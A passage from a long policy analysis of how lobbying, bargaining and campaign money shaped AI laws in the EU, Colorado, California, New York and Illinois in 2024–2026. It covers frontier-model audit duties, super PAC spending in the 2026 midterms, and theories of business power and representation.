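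The Parliament's left wing and member states secured a ban on tools that generate intimate images of people without their consent. xAI's model Grok had produced millions of sexual deepfakes the previous winter. The Commission had not proposed the ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material and applies from December 2026. It requires providers to take measures to stop their models from generating such images, instead of relying only on action against the people who request or share them.

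According to Caroli, who worked on the original Act in the Parliament, left-wing members used their influence to secure this ban and let the right pursue industry's priorities, expecting the Commission and member states to block the sector exemptions. This strategy nearly failed. She considers the final result reasonably balanced, but says it frustrated both civil society and industry. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that business complaints about the wider simplification drive continued in July.

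### When the two sides protected the public

AI developers and the businesses that use AI protect the public when one side needs something from the other that the public also needs. But they have a reason to work together to remove any duty that costs them both money.

| Point | What developers and deployers got | What it meant for people subject to AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Information about models and tools, in both places | Deployers and software firms learn about risks from developers | Protection, because those firms can spot more faults |
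| Contracts that shift liability, in Colorado | Neither side can make the other pay for its own discrimination | Protection, because each keeps a reason to be careful |
| Compensation, in Colorado | Each company pays only its own share | A cost, because victims lose out when one company cannot pay |
| Risk and impact assessments, in Colorado | Both save the expense | A cost, because faults may surface only after a rejection |
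| High-risk duties, in the EU | Both can postpone the expense | A cost until the duties apply |
| AI in machinery, in the EU | Manufacturers avoid overlapping rules | Uncertain until the Commission writes the new requirements |
| Intimate images, in the EU | Developers must prevent them | Protection, which came from politicians and not from deployers |

The clearest open conflict between developers and deployers, in spring 2025, helped block a weaker version of Colorado's Act. But the Act never took effect, so the deadlock protected nobody in practice. The two sides later settled their dispute by accepting relative fault, which left victims with the risk that one company could not pay its share.

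Colorado's consumers did have representatives in the talks, however. The working group included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Community Economic Defense Project and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. The Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition testified in favour of the bill. These organisations may have judged, reasonably, that an enforceable right to notice and correction was better than an Act that might never take effect. But the working group met in private, so the people they represented could not see what their representatives had given up in the negotiations.

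Some groups had weaker representation than others. Unions spoke for workers, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may not belong to a union. The official witness list for the May hearing includes the teachers' union and school executives but no organisation of students, tenants or job seekers.

Having a spokesman did not guarantee patients equal treatment. Late in the talks, members argued over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers completely. The final law exempts hospitals from most of its duties except in employment decisions, though they must give patients a general notice and explain decisions about financial assistance. It treats insurers covered by a separate state law on algorithms as already compliant in their insurance business. A nurse rejected by a hospital's hiring tool will therefore have more rights under the law than a patient whose treatment the same hospital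 decides with the help of AI.

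## How bargaining changed American state laws on frontier AI

Hospitals and employers had less at stake in the state laws on frontier AI, which bind only the companies that train the largest models. The bargaining was mainly between developers, their investors, safety organisations and state governors. This bargaining is easier to trace than Colorado's private talks, because legislatures publish successive versions of a bill and committee staff record who supported or opposed it.

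### Five texts compared

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, then rewrote it by agreement with the governor. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 315 |
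|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that had spent over $100 million on training | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, and no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes, with a similar ban on release | Yes | Yes |
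| Outside audit | Yearly | None | Accounts differ | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes, to state officials |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | None in the Act | None in the Act | Employees |
| Who can sue over safety duties | Attorney general, including for damages | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
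| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Published accounts disagree about New York's audit duty. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed an audit duty and negotiators later removed it. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no audit duty in the final law.

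Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training computation faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 limits the same developer's penalty to $1 million per violation.

### California after the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and many start-up founders. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, and OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. According to The Hill, several prominent California Democrats in Congress also had concerns. Supporters included the safety organisations that sponsored the bill, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, the head of xAI.

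In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its requests included dropping a planned regulatory division and preventing the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Legislators largely granted both requests in the August amendments, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company's written request followed within weeks by a matching change is stronger evidence of influence than a general record of lobbying.

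Newsom gave a different kind of reason for his veto. In his veto message, excerpted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047.

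The group's final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, to add transparency and reporting duties to SB 53 in July. Analysts for the California Legislature (2025) list three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The report gave them and Wiener duties that the governor's own experts had endorsed.

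The July version of SB 53 also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety plan, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators removed this duty before the final vote. An analysis from the California Legislature lists other late changes:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
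- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so the Act would not protect an outside tester who lost her contract for reporting a danger.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. They send summaries to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential.
- Cities and counties lost the power to write their own rules on frontier models.

All of these changes favoured developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in its last weeks. According to a news report reposted on a blog (meetrajeshwar, 2025), OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, and Wiener had appealed directly to the major AI companies. Trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed it.

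The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) found that amendments had removed audit duties from four bills: SB 53, one on AI in healthcare and two on companion chatbots. It is harder to establish who had them removed. As a possible explanation, the committee quoted a letter in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards. The letter concerned another bill, so it shows what industry thought about audits but does not prove that industry had them removed from these four bills.

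The working group's advice does not explain the removal either, because the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes independent evaluation as one of the group's primary recommendations. SB 53 follows the group's advice on publishing and reporting but not on outside checks. It also still covers only the largest models, a limit that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. This suggests that he vetoed SB 1047 more for the weight of its duties than for its narrow scope, though he could reasonably have thought that scope mattered less in a lighter law.

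### New York's changes after the vote

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version in March 2026.

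Most of the new text in New York's RAISE Act came from California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the amended Act dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold. The change helps some start-ups. A company with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue might have had full duties under the original Act because of what it spent on training, but its low revenue exempts it from most of them under the amended Act. Universities engaged in academic research are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

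Hochul's stated objection cannot explain every change, since making a vague duty specific did not require cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and NYU Stern describes heavy influence by the industry over months of negotiation. By then a super PAC was campaigning against Alex Bores, one of the Act's two sponsors. The legislature had little leverage because refusing the changes risked a veto.

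The sponsors saved some provisions. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California usually allows 15 days. It also gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules, so the state can add detail without passing another statute.

### Private assessors in California

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The same month he signed AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

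The first version of SB 813 was close to the proposal in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the proposal, the government would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one of them. A developer that did so and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, when he wrote the proposal.

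He favors private bodies partly because he doubts that an ordinary agency could write standards fast enough for models that developers update almost weekly. Rival bodies could try different tests and compete on cost, and they could oversee a company's whole approach to safety instead of one model at a time. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. The scheme depends on the legal protection because joining is voluntary, and developers would join only if it served them better than existing law.

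The first version of SB 813 offered much wider protection from lawsuits than Ball's paper proposed. Senate staff described it as near-total immunity from claims for injury and property damage, which a victim could overcome only by proving intentional misconduct. In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts it on the road anyway, and one of its cars kills a pedestrian. Her family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also warned that private certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

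The bill's opponents wanted incompatible things. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates objected to the immunity, while TechNet complained that industry might be underrepresented in the certifying bodies. One coalition doubted that any existing organisation could qualify as a certifier, except perhaps the sponsor. The bill then changed repeatedly:

1. **April 2025.** The author replaced the immunity with a presumption that developers of certified models had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with evidence.
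2. **January 2026.** The presumption was gone, and the bill now proposed a state commission on AI standards.
3. **July 2026.** At Encode's request, the author agreed to let legislative leaders appoint the commission's civil society and worker representatives.
4. **End of August 2026.** The commission had disappeared, and with it both guaranteed seats. The California Chamber had argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry.

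The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria for assessors by January 2028, but no company has to hire an assessor. An audit done to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive, so injured people kept their right to sue. The agency's working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults unions and consumer organisations only "as appropriate", so workers lost their promised place in setting standards.

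From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The audit firm BABL AI testified for the bill, and the Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to oppose it.

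Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic endorsed both bills in August and OpenAI did so hours before Newsom signed them. Publicly, both companies spoke of the growing power of AI and the need for safeguards. They also had practical reasons to support the bills, which do not require developers to undergo an audit, though a good audit report could help them in court. Illinois will require both companies to find auditors by 2028, and a recognised profession would make that easier. Anthropic had also already wanted governments to license evaluators.

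### Whether assessors can be independent

California, like Illinois, lets developers pay the people who check them if the fee does not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but assessors can still hope to be hired again. Suppose an assessor makes $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and could keep the work for nine more years. If a failing report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the client, it costs the assessor $1.35 million on average. Suppose also that passing an unsafe model carries a 5 per cent chance of losing a state designation worth $10 million in profit, which costs the assessor $500,000 on average. The state would have to raise that chance above 13.5 per cent before the assessor would do better financially by failing the unsafe model.

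Pollution audits provide some evidence for this worry. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) compared auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors whom researchers assigned at random. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors paid by factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

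An earlier text of SB 813 barred assessors from any financial, operational or management dependence on the company they assessed. A late edit removed the word "financial" and allowed payment at market rates. The edit is defensible, because a strict reading of the old wording might have excluded anyone a developer paid. But Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests a better solution, in which government or a pooled fund would pay evaluators so that none relied on a particular developer. Neither California bill adopted this approach.

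### Three explanations for the final texts

If industry pressure shapes these laws, expensive duties should shrink after large companies object, whatever experts advise. Industry pressure explains the smaller penalties in both states and the loss of audits from SB 53 better than anything else on record. It explains less well why SB 53 became law, because trade associations opposed the bill to the end. The timing of changes also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving influence, and a governor who disliked strict rules could have demanded the same cuts without any lobbying.

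If the merits of the arguments decided what the bills said, the bills would follow evidence and expert advice even where no powerful group gained. The working group's effect on SB 53 fits this explanation, as does the removal of immunity from SB 813 after Senate staff explained who would bear the cost. The handling of audits fits less well, because a shortage of qualified auditors is a good reason to delay an audit requirement, as Illinois did by starting its audits in 2028, but a weaker reason to drop it.

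If fear of differing state laws drives bargaining, later states should copy the weak provisions of earlier laws as well as the strong ones. The shared thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue are good evidence that they do. Developers wanted to avoid conflicting duties, and legislators had their own reason to match other states, because aligned laws might better withstand federal preemption, according to MultiState (2025). These motives explain why New York used California's wording, but not why it kept a shorter reporting deadline.

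Illinois at first looks like a problem for all three, because the state required audits even though industry had resisted them, auditors lacked settled standards, and no other state had such a rule. TechNet's representative told a committee in May 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Yet the House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

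The largest difference was that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. NYU Stern describes a fierce technology lobby that included neither company, so legislators could tell TechNet that two of the firms facing the audits accepted them. Opposition is weaker when the industry splits, so pressure still explains part of the result. In 2024 Anthropic thought that governments needed to experiment before deciding what tests to require, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing and a power to block unsafe models. Persuasion may have influenced a company as well as legislators.

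The audits also fit the shared template. California had already made large developers write and publish safety plans, and Illinois adds an audit of whether they follow a similar plan. A developer can comply without changing anything it does for California or New York, so legislators who feared conflicting state laws had little reason to object. The extra cost is also smaller than it would have been under SB 1047, the 2024 bill that would have introduced plans, audits and possible damages all at once.

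A mandatory audit bill in California or New York would help distinguish between these explanations. If industry's position is decisive, the bill should pass once the largest developers support it, even if trade associations still object. If the main worry is that state laws will differ, its chances should depend on how closely it copies the Illinois law. If legislators respond to evidence, they will probably pay most attention to whether the first Illinois audits find faults that developers had missed.

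## Public attention and campaign money

Probably few voters followed the bargaining over audits and penalties in Sacramento or Albany. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that this kind of inattention is a main source of business power, because organised business usually wins on issues that voters ignore and loses much of its advantage once they start to care.

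### Quiet and noisy politics

Culpepper's main evidence came from the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of the second company's managers, who may then lose their jobs. Managers therefore cared a great deal about the rules, while hardly anyone else did. Politicians could win few votes and journalists few readers by mastering the subject, so both tended to rely on what managers told them. Governments also left much of the detail to working groups in which managers' organisations had seats. Culpepper found that managers generally got the takeover rules they wanted. They had more trouble over executive pay, which made voters angry enough that politicians could gain by opposing managers.

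Wilson expected the result to depend on who bears a rule's costs and who benefits. In Culpepper's theory, the same rule could fail one year and pass the next because public attention changed, even if its costs and benefits did not. Applied to AI safety, the theory predicts that developers will do best on points such as who counts as a qualified auditor, and worst on whether governments should regulate AI at all. It also predicts that developers will prefer technical committees to televised hearings and that, if they spend money on elections, they will avoid reminding voters about AI.

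The theory is hard to test, because news coverage can follow a defeat for business as well as cause one. For example, companies that fall out may take their quarrel to reporters. People can also pay attention to AI without paying attention to a particular clause. A voter who is furious about a data centre near her home may never hear that an audit checks only whether a developer follows its own plan.

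### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans favoured regulation well before the 2026 campaign. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates" cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58 per cent were concerned the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

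Trust in companies was low, though it had risen. In 2025, 31 per cent of adults told Gallup they had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21 per cent in 2023. The question covered businesses of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to trust in developers. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to about half in 2023, and stayed there through 2025.

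By autumn 2026, many people wanted a pause in AI development as well as rules. In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters thought companies should pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed relevant rules, and 32 per cent wanted development to continue without a pause, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit reported that in an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than it helped. These polls asked different questions from the 2025 ones, so we cannot compare the results to measure how far opinion moved.

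None of these answers shows how many people would choose a candidate based on the issue. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, where 80 per cent (240,000) support mandatory audits and the other 60,000 oppose them. If 1 per cent of the supporters would switch their vote to a candidate because she backs audits, she gains 2,400 votes. If 6 per cent of the opponents would switch away from her, perhaps because their jobs depend on AI companies, she loses 3,600. She would have a net loss of 1,200 votes for backing a policy that four in five voters support.

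AI ranked low among voters' concerns for most of this period. In 2025, very few people named it in response to Gallup's open-ended monthly question about the country's most important problem. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. In late October, the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) summarised the polls as showing that people were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decided their votes.

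The exit poll seems to contradict this. It is good evidence that AI had become a noisy issue by November 2026, but weaker evidence that voters had catastrophic risk in mind. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But voters can call several issues a major factor, and they are more likely to call an issue important when a pollster names it. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70 per cent opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life.

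### Two networks with AI industry money

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence who would write federal AI rules. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws. Public First formed within months to oppose it and wanted stronger safeguards. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' election spending, describes how each network was organised. The figures for donations to Leading the Future come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and run to the end of March. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which relies on Public First's own account of its spending.

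| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
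| Non-profit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The contest was partly among AI companies and their investors. Scripps News reported that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections. The condition limits what Anthropic paid for, but a group that receives $40 million for other work can keep more of its remaining money for campaigns.

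Citation Needed mentions critics who think Anthropic wants policies that would benefit its business. OpenAI's president and Andreessen had an equally plain financial interest in lighter rules. Donors on either side may also believe what they say. Neither network represented people who wanted AI development to stop. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group that describes itself as made up of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary.

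### Why the totals differ

Newspapers published very different totals for this spending, mostly because they counted different things.

- **Money promised, raised or spent.** Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million. Federal filings to the end of March showed that its main committee had received $75.5 million and spent $24.4 million.
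- **Spending that federal filings omit.** CNBC's count of filings up to 20 October, relayed by UA.News, gives about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards. The networks' own totals are higher. Part of the gap is probably spending in the last two weeks and in state elections. Part may be advertisements by the non-profit arms, which NOTUS explains do not have to appear in these filings if they avoid phrases such as "vote for".
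- **Which groups count.** The $250 million in White's headline includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent far more than the AI groups.

Reported spending by AI groups also varies for a single Senate race. Within days of the election, reports put their spending on Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, at $2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission. The highest adds a linked committee, Building the Future, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The middle figure may come from earlier filings.

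### What the win rates hide

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent, but a network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who would win anyway. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance. On average, 41 of the 48 will win even if the network's money changes no votes.

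Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites WIRED's estimate that it spent about $10 million on the general election. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public First's lower win rate of 59 per cent does not show that its money was less effective, because it may have chosen harder contests.

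Losses are equally hard to interpret. Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points, but The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. Nobody knows how she would have done without the $4.8 million.

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent between $8.1 million and $8.3 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for both sides is lower, at $21.3 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to 35.

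Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores's past work for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration authorities, rather than his record on AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Culpepper's theory would predict this choice, since an industry with an unpopular cause does better when voters are thinking about something else. Bores responded by telling voters who was paying for the advertisements. It is unclear which side gained from the exchange. Lasher won by four points, a margin small enough that the advertisements could have decided the race, but he also had the support of Governor Hochul and of a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. He too campaigned on AI safety, so his victory was hardly a vote against it.

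Leading the Future also lost donor support over the attack. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and that the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks then did much less in the general election than they had in the primaries.

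Even so, the money may have influenced people who were not on the ballot in New York. White told public radio that a single junior member of Congress would matter little, and that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates considering stricter AI rules (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Win rates would not capture a candidate who quietly dropped an audit proposal after seeing $8 million spent against Bores. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare what candidates said about AI before and after the primary, and ask their staff about any differences.

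Some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose frontier AI bill the White House had opposed, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He beat a sitting senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Spending on a candidate also does not guarantee that he will support the donors' position. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors opposed.

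The network may need only enough Senate allies to block a bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded its opponents after the election. If the network's safe-seat winners include 41 senators who will resist strict audits, they can block a bill requiring them even if the network loses every close race.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption offers a better test of Culpepper's prediction than the elections do, because Congress faced much the same question repeatedly while public attention grew. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The clause attracted so little notice that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it was there. State officials and child-safety groups then publicised the clause, and on 1 July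 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The sequence fits the theory, but opposition was less complete than the vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. Most voters were still paying little attention to AI. Much of the opposition came from organised groups, including 40 state attorneys general who wanted to keep their own powers. Their victory could equally support the pluralists' view that one set of concentrated interests can check another.

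In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new wording in Congress, but it did not become law. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

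An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency had no such power.

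In Congress, the proposals for preemption became narrower:

1. **July 2025.** Senators removed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.
2. **June 2026.** The draft Great American AI Act proposed three years. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states opposed it.
3. **July 2026.** The FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state duties on developers only for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It kept state rules on subjects such as protecting minors.
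4. **November 2026.** After Democrats won both chambers, Representative Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws.

Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan may advance the new version without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. By late November, Congress had not passed a law that overrides state AI rules.

Industry's position weakened as public attention grew, as Culpepper would expect. Its financial case included an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. If the issue had been obscure, legislators might have accepted the estimate because they had no other.

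The test is still imperfect, because control of Congress changed along with public attention. Democrats might have rewritten the bill even if voters had never heard of it. The Justice Department's support for xAI's lawsuit, a less visible move by the administration, also left Colorado's unions with a weaker fallback, even though far more Americans were worried about AI by then than had ever heard of the Colorado Act. The White House Accord came a few weeks before the election but created no enforceable duties. Public attention seems to have protected the states' right to make rules better than it protected the content of those rules.

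### Whose preferences American policy follows

Culpepper expects politicians to follow voters when an issue gets a lot of public attention, but Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found little sign that ordinary voters have influence of their own. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policy changes, mostly from 1981 to 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated what people on the median income wanted and what people richer than 90 per cent of the population wanted, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed each change.

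All three predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at them one at a time. When they put all three into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income people almost vanished. Moving from the lowest level of support to the highest changed the estimated chance of adoption by these amounts:

| Whose support | Change in the chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
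| People at the 90th income percentile | 76 percentage points |
| Interest groups | 56 percentage points |

The political system also favoured the status quo. When about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. On that record, an audit rule with 80 per cent support in a poll would be more likely to fail than to pass.

Critics pointed out that the two income groups usually want the same thing. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien went back to the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals and disagreed on only 185. On those, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) questioned the statistical model, because when two groups' opinions move together so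 closely, small errors in measuring them can make one group look powerful and the other powerless. The model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. They accepted that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but called it democracy by coincidence because it depends on richer people wanting them too. They and their critics agree on how often middle-income people win but disagree about why. The reason matters most where the interests of middle-income and richer people diverge. This could happen over a tax on AI developers' profits, which would mainly cost shareholders. It is less likely over rules to prevent catastrophic AI accidents, because such accidents would harm rich people too.

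For AI safety rules, the finding about interest groups may matter more than the one about income. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation between what interest groups collectively wanted and what middle-income people wanted. Their measure subtracts the groups on one side of an issue from those on the other, which may help explain why a split in the industry is useful to the public. In Illinois, OpenAI's and Anthropic's support would have offset some of TechNet's opposition.

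The study covers only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. It therefore leaves out the obscure clauses on which Culpepper expects business to do best, and it may understate interest groups' success.

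## Who speaks for the public: advocacy groups, public advocates and citizens' assemblies

Some interest groups exist to speak for ordinary people, and governments can set up a public advocate or a citizens' assembly to do the same. All three substitute for a public that, as Olson explained, has trouble organising itself.

| | Advocacy group | Public advocate | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
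| Who chooses it | Its founders | Usually a governor or attorney general | A lottery among people willing to attend |
| Who pays | Members, foundations, rich donors, sometimes companies | The state, often through a levy on regulated companies | Usually whoever called it |
| What it can do | Lobby, publish, sue, campaign | Take part in a regulator's hearings, with legal rights | Recommend |
| How the public can correct it | Contradict it, or stop giving | Complain, or vote out the politician who chose its head | Contradict it, usually after the members have gone home |

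### How a group comes to speak for others

Nobody elected the three groups that sponsored SB 53 in California to speak for people at risk from AI. Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation always begins with someone claiming to represent others, and that an election is only one setting for such claims. In his account, a "maker" tells an audience that someone (the "subject") stands for a group of people as the maker portrays them (the "object"). He calls the actual people the "referent".

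One of the three sponsors, Encode, began as a youth organisation. When it tells a committee that young people fear AI, Encode is both the maker and the subject of the claim, and the committee is the audience. The object is young people as Encode describes them, as fearful. The referent is all young people, including those who like AI or never think about it. Encode's description is selective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that representation also leaves out some opinions and interests.

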